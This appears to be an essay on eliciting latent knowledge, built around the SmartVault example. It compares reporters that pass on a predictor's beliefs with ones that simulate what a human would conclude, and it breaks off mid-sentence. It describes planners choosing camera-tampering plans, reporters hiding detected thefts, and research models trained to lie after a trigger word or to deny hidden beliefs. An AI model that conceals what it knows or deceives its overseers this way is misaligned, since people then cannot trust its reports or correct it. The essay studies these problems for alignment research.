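# Why eliciting latent knowledge must report a predictor's mistaken beliefs

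## The vault, the predictor and three kinds of reporter

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI system to report what it has worked out about the world when its ordinary output leaves that information out. For example, a system that predicts what a camera will show may have to work out whether somebody is about to tamper with the camera, but it outputs only a picture. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of alignment. ARC announced the work in *ARC's first technical report* and described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

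Christiano and colleagues concentrate on cases in which the predictor has the facts right but its answers might not convey them. But a predictor can also be mistaken. If it believes a stolen diamond is still in the vault, a faithful report of that belief is a false answer about the vault. Anyone who trains a system to answer questions has to decide whether they want the predictor's beliefs or the facts about the vault, and the decision depends on some details of how the system works.

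### The SmartVault

The standard example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a single diamond. It has a great many sensors and actuators (devices that let a machine act on its surroundings), which in the right combination can stop even very sophisticated robberies. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators well enough to protect the diamond, so the owner leaves this to an AI.

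The predictor is the central part of the AI. It takes in the camera footage so far and a plan, which is a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that plan. People watch some of these forecast videos and judge how good the outcome looks, and another model learns to predict their judgements. A search procedure, the planner, then goes through many plans and picks one whose forecast video should get a high rating from people. Christiano and colleagues suggest imagining the planner as a brute-force search, since a cleverer search would not change the basic picture.

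Nobody has to understand the plan for this to work, which is useful because the best plans may be far too complicated for a person to follow. It is also a weakness, because the planner chooses by the video alone. Suppose the diamond stays where it is under one plan, but under another a thief takes it and leaves a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The two videos can look exactly alike, and then the two plans score the same.

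More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but do not want to depend on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may get round them all, and partly because the owner would then be adding sensors to guard the diamond against the owner's own AI. The Alignment Research Center's later piece, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, warns that repeatedly hardening the measurements can produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

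Their preferred remedy is to ask the predictor. The reason to think it has latent knowledge to elicit is that if a plan ends with somebody tampering with the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show afterwards, its calculations must have taken the tampering into account somehow. This is a good reason when the forecast depends on the tampering, but a much weaker one when the predictor could have forecast the right picture without noticing the tampering, as happens when the thief's fake looks just like what the predictor already expected.

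Christiano and colleagues divide the predictor's work into two stages, figuring out what is going on and then extracting a video from the result. They add a second output, the reporter, which shares the first stage and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?". An owner with an honest reporter could reject every plan for which the answer is "no" without learning how the theft would work.

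The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy scenes. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can tell what happened from the video and the plan, and the reporter is rewarded for matching their answers. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly when the plans get too hard for people to follow.

Christiano and colleagues consider only questions that have a clear answer. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off has clearly stolen it. They set aside puzzles about what counts as the same diamond, such as whether it is still the same one after someone has replaced its carbon atoms one at a time over many years. So in every case considered here, there is a fact about whether the diamond is in the vault, regardless of who knows it.

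### Two ways to arrive at an answer

Two reporters can do equally well on the easy scenes but differ on the hard ones. To show how, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes stand for things that might be the case. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and each node has a number for how likely it is given its immediate causes. A tiny net for the vault might have nodes for the plan, whether a thief gets in, whether anyone tampers with the camera, where the diamond is, and the video. Arrows run into the video node from the diamond and tampering nodes, since what the camera shows depends on both.

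The numbers at the separate nodes fix the probability of every complete story about the vault. If the nodes are x₁ to xₙ, the rule is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ),

where the parents of a node are the nodes with arrows into it. To make a forecast, the predictor sets the nodes for the plan and for the video so far to their known values, works out how probable the various settings of all the other nodes then are, and reads off the probabilities for the rest of the video. If it expects the camera to show a diamond because a thief will tamper with it, the tampering has to turn up somewhere in those probabilities.

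In this story, people also reason with a Bayes net, but its nodes are different from the predictor's. Nobody thinks a real neural network is this tidy. Christiano and colleagues defend the simplification by saying that they want a method that works however the predictor thinks, which rules out any method that fails on a Bayes net. They also expect a realistic predictor to do something similar at least some of the time.

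The reporter they hope for is the direct translator, which converts the values the predictor has settled on for its own nodes into values for the human nodes. In their example, the predictor has no node for "where the diamond is" but has one for every point in space, recording what is there. A person's net has one node for the diamond, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then answers with the human description that fits that location, regardless of how the room looks on video.

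They fear a reporter called the human simulator. It takes only the plan and the video from the predictor, including both the observed and the predicted footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them. It ignores everything else the predictor has computed about the vault.

An example with made-up numbers shows how far a person's beliefs about a plan can differ from the predictor's. Before seeing the forecast video, a person who knows the plan assigns probability 0.90 to the diamond staying put, 0.09 to a theft in plain view and 0.01 to a theft hidden by a doctored picture. The video then shows a diamond, which rules out the theft in plain view and raises the person's probability of a hidden theft to 0.01/(0.90 + 0.01), or about 0.011. The predictor, however, has inferred that the plan leaves a door unlocked and feeds the camera an old recording. It assigns 0.97 to a hidden theft,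 0.02 to the diamond staying put and 0.01 to a theft in plain view. The camera will show a diamond in the first two cases, so the predictor assigns probability 0.99 to such a video.

The direct translator reads off the 0.97 and reports that the diamond is gone. For the human simulator, Christiano and colleagues give a formula, which multiplies the person's suspicion on seeing a safe-looking diamond by the predictor's confidence that the diamond will look safe:

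P(tampering, as reported) = P_human(tampering | diamond looks safe) × P_predictor(diamond looks safe).

Here that comes to 0.011 × 0.99, or about 1 per cent. The predictor was 97 per cent sure of a hidden theft, but the owner learns almost nothing of this.

On the easy scenes the two reporters give the same answers, so rewarding correct answers there doesn't favour either one. Astral Codex Ten's introductory post, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, compares the outcome to a coin flip. Their answers differ only where the video misleads people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the simplest such case, in which two worlds have identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other somebody has hacked the camera and taken it. Asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator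 answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, still use the two names, now for present-day language models. Their direct translator faithfully reports what a model internally represents, and their human simulator reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

### When the predictor is fooled as well

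In both of those examples the predictor is right about the theft, so it is easy to confuse reporting what the predictor has worked out, as the direct translator does, with telling the truth. The blog introduction describes only a choice between telling the truth and telling people what they think is the truth, which omits a reporter that faithfully passes on the predictor's mistake. Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as filling in what a person *should* believe, and the human simulator as filling in what a person *would* believe. "Should" may mean what a person ought to believe given everything the predictor has worked out, or given the facts, and these differ when the predictor is wrong.

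"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that the predictor can be mistaken. In one of its proposals, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool other people who are watching. The operator knows what really happened, and so can supply the correct answers for training. The paper adds in a parenthesis that the operator will sometimes think of a trick that fools the AI too, and that the direct translator will then lose marks for a wrong answer. The hope is only that the translator won't lose marks unnecessarily.

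To keep the two readings apart, it helps to compare them with another reporter, the truth-teller, which always reports what is actually true. The truth-teller is an ideal that nobody proposes to build. A reporter has only the predictor's state to work from, so it cannot recover a fact that left no trace in that state.

This example and its figures are invented. Suppose the vault carries out 1,000 plans, one per run, and someone later finds out what happened in each. In 900 runs the diamond stays in the vault. In 60 a thief takes it in full view of the camera. In 30 a thief uses a trick that hides the theft from the camera, but the predictor recognises the trick. In the remaining 10 a thief swaps the diamond for a fake so good that the predictor also mistakes it for the diamond. The forecast video is accurate every time, and the people who judge by it have no other information.

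For simplicity, beliefs are treated as yes or no from here on. The Bayes-net predictor uses probabilities, and a fuller treatment would have to include the probability it assigned in each run. In this example, the predictor believes either that the diamond is in the vault or that it is gone, and each reporter answers either "diamond" or "no diamond".

| What happens | Runs | Forecast video shows | Predictor's view | Human simulator | Direct translator | Truth-teller |
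|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays | 900 | a diamond | diamond | "diamond" | "diamond" | "diamond" |
| Theft in full view | 60 | no diamond | no diamond | "no diamond" | "no diamond" | "no diamond" |
| Hidden theft that the predictor recognises | 30 | a diamond | no diamond | "diamond" | "no diamond" | "no diamond" |
| Swap for a fake that fools the predictor | 10 | a diamond | diamond | "diamond" | "diamond" | "no diamond" |
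| **Total "diamond" answers** | | | | 940 | 910 | 900 |
| **Wrong answers** | | | | 40 | 10 | 0 |

The human simulator is wrong in all 40 runs where the video is misleading. The direct translator is right in 30 of those, because the predictor detected the trick and the translator reports what the predictor believes. The direct translator and the truth-teller differ only in the other 10. Anyone who tested the two only on the remaining 990 runs would find that they always agreed, and could reasonably conclude that they were the same.

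The sizes of the groups matter little, as long as the last one is not empty. A more skilful thief would enlarge it, and a better predictor would move runs from it into the group above. But if the predictor has any limits at all, it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee that the last group is empty.

The forecast in those 10 runs is also correct. The predictor expects the diamond to stay, so it predicts that the camera will show a diamond. The camera shows a fake, which looks the same. Checking the predictor only against the footage would not reveal that it is wrong about what is in the vault.

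We need two ideas from the philosophy of mind to say that the predictor is *wrong* in these runs. The content of an internal state is what the state represents about the world, and it sets the conditions under which the state is true or false. A state misrepresents when its content is false on that occasion. I'll call the predictor's state when it takes the diamond to be in the vault the "diamond state". If the content of the diamond state is "the diamond is in the vault", then the state is true in the 900 runs where the diamond stays and misrepresents in the 10 where a fake has replaced it.

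The table assumes that the diamond state has that content. But somebody could read the state, which occurs in 910 runs, as meaning "a diamond or a convincing fake", which is true in all of them. The description of the direct translator does not settle which reading is correct. Christiano and colleagues describe translation as two steps, one from the predictor's net to reality and another from reality to the human net. They admit that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. They rely on the idea that the predictor forecasts well because its net really corresponds to the world in some way. In the 10 runs with the fake, the forecast is good even though the diamond is gone, so a good forecast alone doesn't show that the predictor is mistaken about the diamond.

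## The case for reporting what the predictor believes

In the 10 runs where a fake has fooled the predictor, the direct translator answers "diamond" although the vault holds no diamond. Anyone who defends that answer has to explain why a system meant to inform people should tell them something false. We can suppose for now that the diamond state means "the diamond is in the vault", so the predictor is mistaken in these runs.

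The original statement of the problem allows the reporter to pass on a predictor's mistaken belief but does not require it. Christiano and colleagues count a trained system as a success if it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer. In a fooled run, "diamond" passes this test because the predictor has no idea that "no diamond" would be better. "No diamond" also passes, because it is the true answer and the predictor can at most believe, not know, that it is worse. There are five main reasons to require the reporter to pass on the mistaken belief, and some are stronger than others.

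### What the reporter has to work from

Suppose the fake is so good that it leaves the predictor in the same state that a real diamond would. The reporter reads only that state, so it has to treat the 900 runs with a diamond and the 10 with a fake alike. If it always says "diamond", it is right in 900 of the 910 runs, or 98.9 per cent, whereas always saying "no diamond" would catch all 10 fakes but raise 900 false alarms. Guessing doesn't help either. A reporter that said "no diamond" in 10 of these runs picked at random would, on average, catch about 0.1 fakes and raise about 9.9 false alarms.

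So even someone who cared only about true answers would accept "diamond" if they had to get their answers from this state. A human operator who staged the theft may know the diamond is gone, but the reporter can't read that knowledge from the state because it isn't there.

This argument depends on the two states being identical, and they may not be. Suppose a sensor in the pedestal registers two grams too much. The reading is somewhere in the predictor's internal state but doesn't affect what the predictor concludes about the diamond. A reporter could learn to use that reading and correctly answer "no diamond". It would then be a second predictor using the first one's data, and it would sometimes be right where a translator is wrong. The limit on information explains why no reporter can always tell the truth, but not why a reporter should report the predictor's belief when it could give a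 more accurate answer.

### Ignorance and concealment

Two hypothetical vaults go through the same 1,000 runs. The first has a weak predictor, which misses all 40 hidden thefts, and a direct translator. The second has a stronger predictor, which recognises 30 of the 40, and a human simulator. Both systems answer "diamond" in the same 940 runs, and both are wrong in the same 40. Scoring their answers against the facts would not distinguish them, yet they need different repairs. The first needs a better predictor, while the second needs a reporter that reveals the 30 thefts its predictor already detected. To know which repair to make, an owner has to compare the answers with what the predictor believed.

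Researchers who work on lie detectors for language models have run into the same problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a detector cannot simply look for false statements, because models can be mistaken. For example, they would not expect a detector to flag a model that gives a wrong answer about an event because of its training cutoff. They would limit the target to cases where the model believes one thing and says the opposite. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distinction, so a less accurate model can still be honest.

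*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) says a transcript contains a "knowing falsehood" if the model's final response asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything earlier in the transcript. The paper notes that a knowing falsehood can be objectively true. It also describes two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same denial is a lie from that model and honest from the other.

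The vault example shows why it matters when a statement is true but the speaker believes it is false. Suppose the predictor wrongly concludes that a thief has taken the diamond and doctored the picture. The human simulator answers "diamond" because the video looks normal. A standard of truth accepts this answer because it is true. A standard that requires the reporter to pass on only what the predictor *knows* also accepts it, since nobody can know of a theft that never took place. But this reporter left out an alarm because the video looked fine, and it would do the same in a real theft. This fault can be found only by comparing the reporter's answer with what the predictor believes.

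Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looked for a trace of the difference inside small models. Nyoma trained GPT-2, an early language model, to answer simple factual questions correctly, but wrongly after a trigger word. A separate model, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma then measured how much of the structure in each model's internal activity remained after removing the eight strongest patterns. For the same wrong answers, the triggered model scored 0.165 and the naive liar 0.077. This is the right contrast to look for, but the evidence is thin. The experiment used a few dozen facts, and only one of the two models saw the trigger word, which could explain some of the gap. Nyoma also assumes that the naive liar has no trace of the right answers, though GPT-2's original training may have left some.

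It is often hard to tell what a model believes. Smith and colleagues gave Google's model Gemini standing instructions that said it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the identity, whereas an instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the plain instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was a false but honest answer, and a tester who assumed that Gemini still believed it was Gemini would have wrongly recorded a lie.

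Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a similar weakness in the models that researchers use to test lie detectors. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The training might instead have changed its belief, or taught it to repeat the sentence as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held beliefs contrary to what they said. They also point out that the problem is circular, because demonstrating a contrary belief is already a form of lie detection.

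These are serious practical difficulties for a standard of belief. A standard of truth would avoid them, but the owner of the second vault could not then describe what was wrong with it.

### Explaining plans and correcting mistakes

The planner's choices depend on what the predictor believes, even when the predictor is wrong. Suppose that after each of the 40 hidden thefts, the owner asks why the system went ahead with a plan that lost the diamond. In 30 cases the predictor foresaw the theft, but the planner went ahead because it judges plans by the forecast video, which looked good. In the other 10, the predictor expected the diamond to stay. A truth-teller would answer "no diamond" all 40 times, so the owner couldn't tell which had happened. The direct translator would answer "no diamond" in the 30 cases and "diamond" in the other 10, so the owner could tell them apart.

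Cooney and colleagues trained models that show how a belief can explain behaviour whether or not it is true. They instructed a model to act on a hidden belief that the user is female, and to deny the belief if asked. They collected its answers to about 2,000 questions, had another model tidy them up, and then trained the model on the answers with the instructions removed. They made a second version that believes the user is male. When a user asked the first version to translate some sentences about a trip to the bakery into French, it chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", and its written reasoning gave the user's gender as the reason. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

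Now suppose the user is a man. The model still uses feminine endings because it believes he is a woman. Someone who learned only the truth, that he is a man, would find the translation baffling.

I think it is fair to reply that the argument from explanation only supports having some way to find out what the predictor believes. The owner could ask both "What does the predictor expect?" and "Is the diamond in the vault?", and want the best available answer to the second question, whatever its source. So the argument does not by itself settle how the reporter should answer the second question. But having only the improved answer would be risky. In the pedestal sensor example, the clever reporter outputs "no diamond" while the planner keeps choosing plans as if the fake were real. The owner gets a correct answer but does not learn that the predictor has a blind spot.

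People can also do more with a mistaken report if they know whose mistake it is. To take some more invented numbers, suppose the owner can have the stone weighed. The scales raise a flag in 90 per cent of cases where the diamond has gone, and in 1 per cent of cases where it is still there. The direct translator says "diamond" in 910 runs. Among these the scales flag 9 of the 10 fakes and 9 of the 900 real diamonds, so a flag raises the chance that the diamond has gone from 1.1 per cent to 50 per cent:

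9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5.

This calculation works only if the weighing is new evidence. If the reporter had already mixed an inspector's opinion into its answer, the owner might count the same opinion twice. A report of the predictor's view alone is easier to combine with other evidence. It also shows people where the predictor needs improvement. When an operator stages a series of tricks, each false report of a diamond identifies a trick that the predictor can't yet recognise.

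The benefit disappears when people have no evidence of their own, or when whatever fools the predictor also makes the scales read wrong. Unfortunately, people in the SmartVault example can check very little for themselves. A report of the predictor's beliefs will help engineers who stage tests more than an owner who has only the camera.

### Honest and truthful answers, formally

The remaining reason is that a limited system can always report its beliefs but not always the truth. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where they define the whole problem as getting an honest agent. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, here its answer to a question, and a utility node stands for the score it receives. Arrows into the decision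 node show what the agent can observe when it answers. Their agent both holds the beliefs and gives the answers, so it corresponds to the predictor and the reporter together in the vault example.

They then distinguish M\*, the causal model of the environment as it really is, from Mᴬ, the agent's own causal model of the environment, which represents what the agent believes. Suppose someone asks the agent about a variable Y, and it answers that Y has the value y.

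- The answer is *truthful* if and only if Y = y in fact.
- The answer is *honest* if and only if y is the most probable value of Y by the agent's own model, given what it observes. In symbols, for every possible value ŷ,

Pr_Mᴬ(Y = y | paᴰ) ≥ Pr_Mᴬ(Y = ŷ | paᴰ),

where paᴰ stands for the observed values of all the nodes with arrows into the decision node D.

In a fooled run, let Y be whether the diamond is in the vault, and let paᴰ be the question, the plan and the footage. The diamond is gone, but suppose the predictor's model gives probability 0.98 to "in the vault" and 0.02 to "gone". The honest answer is then "diamond", because the model gives it the higher probability, even though the truthful answer is "no diamond". In any of the 30 runs where the predictor recognises the trick, its model correctly gives "gone" the higher probability, so "no diamond" is both honest and truthful.

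Friedl and colleagues illustrate honest mistakes with two football referees. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, and he repeats their call when they wrongly report that a player is offside. His picture of the situation is accurate, but he lacks the information to make the right call, and nobody in his position could do better. The second referee has perfect linesmen but thinks they have taken bribes. He believes their reports do not depend on whether the player is offside, so he discounts a correct report and disallows a good goal. He has the information he needs but misunderstands how it came about.

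A run in which the predictor is fooled could resemble either case. If the plan and the footage are the same as they would be with a real diamond, the predictor is like the referee with fallible linesmen. If the plan includes opening a rear hatch at the moment of the swap, and the predictor does not recognize why that matters, it is more like the suspicious referee.

However little an agent knows, it can always answer honestly by giving the answer it considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues mean this when they say that honesty is always attainable, and attainability is a sensible thing to want from a standard. But it doesn't by itself justify reporting beliefs, because an agent can also always say "I don't know" or describe the video. Attainability rules out requiring an agent to always be right, and the arguments about concealment and explanation must then show why a limited system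 should report its beliefs rather than do something else it can manage. Attainability also doesn't mean that anyone can reliably train an honest agent. Two impossibility theorems in the same paper show how feedback on behaviour can instead produce an agent that imitates its evaluator.

Another drawback of the definition is that it asks for a single best guess. A predictor that is 51 per cent sure the diamond is in the vault gives the same answer as one that is 98 per cent sure. When a variable has more than two values, honest answers can also contradict each other. Suppose the predictor gives probability 0.40 to the diamond's being in the vault, 0.35 to its being in a robber's pack and 0.25 to its being out of the country. The honest answer to "Where is the diamond?" is "in the vault". But if the model also has a yes-or-no variable for whether the diamond is in the vault, the honest answer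 about that variable is "no", because "no" has probability 0.60. Friedl and colleagues recognise that a question could instead ask for the agent's probabilities, and say that the definition would then have to change. They chose best guesses partly because current language models mostly make plain assertions, but for a vault it would be better to have the probabilities.

### When honest answers are also true

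Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which the choice between the two standards makes no difference. In suitable environments, if an agent is in a position to guess Y correctly, its best guesses are always correct above some level of capability. A policy is a rule for answering given what the agent observes, and above that level the agent's honest policies are exactly its truthful ones.

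The important condition is being in a position to guess correctly. This means that every possible observation makes a single value of Y the most likely in the true model M\*, and that value is almost certainly the actual one. Friedl and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when the observations determine the value of Y with probability 1.

The capability condition concerns regret, the expected score that an agent loses by not following the best possible policy. The agent's regret must stay below a certain bound in the original environment and also under a wide range of changes to it, for example when a measuring instrument jams. There are some further restrictions:

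- The result holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility node, and leaves room for exceptions.
- The best policy must depend on the environment, so that for some pair of probability distributions no policy is best under both.
- The agent's answer must not influence anything else that affects its score.
- The result covers only observations that have a positive probability of occurring.

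The proof builds on an earlier theorem by two of the co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. If an agent's regret is at most a small number δ, its probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε, where ε is some constant times δ. The observations determine the true value of Y with probability 1, so the agent gives that value a probability of at least 1 − ε and every other value at most ε. If ε is below one half, the agent therefore gives the true value the highest probability.

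The theorem is about correcting errors of understanding in agents that already have enough information, so it offers little reassurance about the worst runs in which the predictor is fooled. Suppose the observations are the same in all 910 runs where the predictor expects the diamond to stay. Given those observations, the true probability that the diamond is in the vault is 900/910, or about 0.989. The theorem requires a probability of 1, so its condition fails, and a more capable predictor would make the same 10 mistakes. If the plan reveals the swap, greater capability could correct the mistake.

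Using the answers to choose plans creates another problem. If "no" leads the owner to cancel a plan, the answer changes where the diamond ends up, and so whether the answer was right. This violates the requirement that the answer not influence anything else that affects the score. One solution is to ask what *would* happen if the vault carried out the plan, since cancelling the plan does not change the answer to that question.

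For both definitions, Friedl and colleagues also assume that M\* and Mᴬ contain the same variables, that every variable has a unique name, and that a question refers to a variable by its name. They also assume that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes. In the vault example, this must mean that the predictor is right about the footage, since it is wrong about the stone.

When both models share a variable called "diamond in the vault", it means "a diamond", not "a diamond or a convincing fake", so a high probability for it in a fooled run is a false belief. But if the predictor's model only had a variable for "a diamond or a convincing fake", the formula for honesty could not answer a question about the diamond, because Mᴬ would contain no diamond variable. If somebody labelled the predictor's variable "diamond" to make the formula work, that label would determine that the predictor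 was wrong.

Friedl and colleagues openly set aside the problem of agents whose concepts differ from ours, and ask what an honest answer would be when a question matches nothing in the agent's model. Christiano and colleagues had this situation in mind when they considered a predictor that represents points in space and has no node for the diamond. The formal account shows how honesty differs from truth once the meanings are fixed, but it does not help to fix them. The other reasons for reporting belief also depend on there being a fact about what the predictor believes.

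### Is a false report any use to the owner?

The natural objection is that the owner wants to keep the diamond and doesn't particularly care what the predictor believes. When the predictor is fooled, a sophisticated system tells the owner that the diamond is still there, so the owner relaxes and the thief has time to get away. The report may well be worse than no report, because the owner might otherwise have sent someone to look.

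For that run the objection is correct, and hearing that the system was honest does not help the owner. But the owner has to choose a reporter before knowing which run it will be. With the human simulator, 40 of 940 "diamond" answers are false, or 4.3 per cent. With the direct translator, 10 of 910 are false, or 1.1 per cent, because it reveals 30 thefts the owner would otherwise have missed. If the predictor's state is the same with the fake as with the diamond, no reporter could catch the remaining 10 without raising false alarms elsewhere.

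Much of the danger also comes from how the owner reads the answer. When the predictor is fooled, "The predictor expects the diamond to stay, with probability 0.98" is still true and gives the owner a reason to check if the stakes are high enough, while "The diamond is safe" is false and discourages checking. A company whose system answers questions from the public may owe people more than an accurate report of the system's beliefs. But an owner who knows that the answers are forecasts, and roughly how often they are wrong, can decide how much to rely on them.

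I am more worried that the 1.1 per cent figure assumes the planner doesn't seek out the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the planner examines a million plans, and one in 10,000 leads the predictor to expect a safe diamond and an unusually attractive video when the diamond will be lost. That makes 100 such plans. If their videos get the highest ratings, the planner will always choose one of them, and a direct translator will always approve it. Knowing the predictor's average error rate then doesn't protect the owner, because the search has selected for errors. The owner would need checks that don't rely on the predictor, or a reporter that says "diamond" only when the predictor is in a position to know.

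## The case for asking only for knowledge, or for truth

A planner may favor plans that the predictor is mistaken about, so asking the reporter for the predictor's beliefs may be the wrong goal. Some researchers want only an assurance that the reporter will always reveal what the predictor knows, and they set no requirement for its mistaken beliefs. Others want the reporter's answers to be true even when the predictor's beliefs are false.

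### A test for hidden knowledge

Christiano and colleagues describe the goal as taking a predictor that has already been trained and producing a version that can also answer questions. The new version must take about as long to run, need a similar amount of computation to train, and predict about as well when nobody asks it anything. It must also never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer.

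The actual test lets the reporter give any answer that the predictor doesn't know to be worse than some other answer. A rule that the reporter may assert only what the predictor knows would be stricter, because the reporter would have to say "I don't know" whenever a fake had fooled the predictor.

To show that a training method fails the test, a critic has to describe a case where the system answers A although it knew A′ was better. Christiano and colleagues list features that together strongly suggest such knowledge. In their list, Z is the fact the question is about, and the loss is the measure of error that training reduces.

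- The question is plainly about Z, both in this case and in the relevant training cases.
- A and A′ are very different answers.
- Z has observable effects, which people roughly understand.
- The AI understands how people use the relevant words, and answers correctly when people can tell what happened.
- Z matters to the loss, so the best forecast would have been different if Z had been different.
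- Some feature of the AI's computation correlates robustly with Z, and the loss is lower because of that correlation.
- In this particular case, the output scores much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would in an imagined world where A was the better answer. The same internal feature is responsible.

The requirement that the correlation itself lowers the loss excludes accidental correlations. Suppose most thefts happen at night, and the predictor keeps track of the time because the lights go off at ten. Its record of the time correlates with theft, but lowers the loss only by helping to predict the lighting. The correlation is therefore no reason to think the predictor knows about thefts.

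The list works well for questions about the camera. Suppose a thief plays an old recording to the camera and then walks in through the front door. To predict correctly that the camera will show an undisturbed room, the predictor must take the tampering into account, so a reporter that denies the tampering fails the test.

The list's implications for the diamond are less clear. Once the recording is playing, the camera shows a diamond whether the thief takes the real one or leaves empty-handed, and the forecast gets the same score either way. So whether the last item on the list holds depends on which imagined world the critic compares with the real one, and Christiano and colleagues say only "some kind of counterfactual". They don't offer the items as necessary conditions, so this doesn't refute them. But an owner who relies on this test might do better to ask about the camera than about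 the diamond.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doesn't define knowledge, for a practical reason. Every method it considers fails in cases where, according to the report, the AI plainly knew better. If researchers ever have to argue about whether an AI "really knew", they will already have made a lot of progress. Until then, people can judge whether an AI knew something, and the report doesn't expect a formal definition before somebody solves the problem.

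This makes sense for people trying to refute proposals, since one blatant failure is enough. It is less helpful to someone who wants to show that a reporter is good, because a reporter with no blatant failures might still fail in the unclear cases.

### What the test leaves open

The fooled runs are among the cases left open, because nobody can know something false. *The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that most philosophers who study knowledge find this overwhelmingly plausible. For example, nobody knew that Hillary Clinton had won the 2016 election, however sure they were, because she lost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that nearly all philosophers take knowledge to require a true belief. A predictor that mistakes a fake for the diamond therefore doesn't know that the diamond is there.

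People sometimes use "know" more loosely, as in "I knew he was dead, until he showed up on my doorstep," an example from a commenter on Abram Demski's post about the problem. If Christiano and colleagues meant "knows" in this sense, their test would forbid answering "no diamond" in a fooled run, since the predictor is confident that "diamond" is the better answer. But they also require a critic to show that the system's answer was unambiguously wrong, and "no diamond" can't count as a failure because it is right in a fooled run.

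So the direct translator, which says "diamond" in these runs, does something that the test doesn't require.

In practice, the test often leaves the reporter less freedom than this suggests. If the predictor knows that the diamond is there in the 900 runs where it stays, the reporter must not answer "no diamond" in any of them. Since the reporter can't distinguish a perfect fake from a real diamond, it must then answer "diamond" for the fake too. It can answer differently for the fake only if something in the state distinguishes the two, such as the pedestal sensor reading two grams too high.

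For the rest of this section, suppose that 4 of the 10 fakes are too heavy in this way and the other 6 leave no trace. The predictor ignores the extra weight and believes that each of the 10 is the diamond. In the 4 runs with a heavy fake, a reporter passes the test whether it uses the reading to say "no diamond" or repeats the predictor's mistake.

The safety problem that worries Christiano and colleagues is AI systems making important decisions without telling people basic facts they understand about the consequences. A fooled predictor doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't understand the facts it leaves out. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that people can deploy powerful AI safely if they get honest answers to plain questions, even without answers to subtle ones. The answers mainly need to distinguish the normal explanation of a reassuring picture from abnormal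 ones. Suppose a camera shows a healthy person, but someone has replaced that person with a lookalike. The picture looks normal only because somebody worked to make it so. A reporter could even say that the lookalike appeared by chance, as long as it didn't say that this was the same person as yesterday.

They also accept that honest answers don't make up for ignorance. On subtle manipulation, they say that an AI unaware of an adversary cannot defend people against it, and they hope for an AI as sophisticated as the attacker. On this view, fixing the fooled runs is a job for whoever improves the predictor.

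This is a reasonable division of labour for false beliefs, but it leaves out correct suspicions that fall short of knowledge. Suppose that in 20 of the 30 hidden thefts that the predictor recognises, it gives a probability of 0.97 that the diamond is gone, and in the other 10 it gives 0.70. It is hard to argue that the predictor unambiguously *knows* about those 10 thefts, so a reporter that said "diamond" in all 10 might pass the test. The direct translator would report the 70 per cent probability of theft, and most owners would then cancel the plan, without any improvement to the predictor. With a reporter that merely passes the test, the owner could lose those 10 diamonds.

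### Knowledge as tracking the truth

Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, suggests that solving the problem may require a definition of knowledge after all, and tries one from the philosopher Robert Nozick. According to Nozick, someone knows that *p* if and only if four conditions hold:

1. *p* is true.
2. The person believes that *p*.
3. If *p* were not true, the person would not believe that *p* (sensitivity).
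4. If *p* were true, the person would believe that *p* (adherence).

The third condition can be read in more than one way. Demski imagines a predictor that sees someone push the first domino in a row and knows that nothing will interfere. It surely knows that the last domino will fall. But if a hand held up the last domino and everything else stayed the same, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so on this reading it fails the sensitivity condition. Demski therefore replaces "would" with conditional probability. The condition then depends on how often the predictor expects the domino to fall when it doesn't. In most of those cases, something earlier in the row will have been different, and the predictor could have noticed.

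Demski then drops the first two conditions, because people can't check directly whether *p* is true, and finding out what the predictor believes is the main difficulty of the problem. That leaves sensitivity and adherence, which Demski combines into a correlation between *p* being true and the reporter saying *p*. Demski claims that establishing a high correlation is necessary and sufficient for people to trust what the reporter says.

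The 1,000 runs show what this measures. For two yes-or-no quantities, the usual correlation coefficient is

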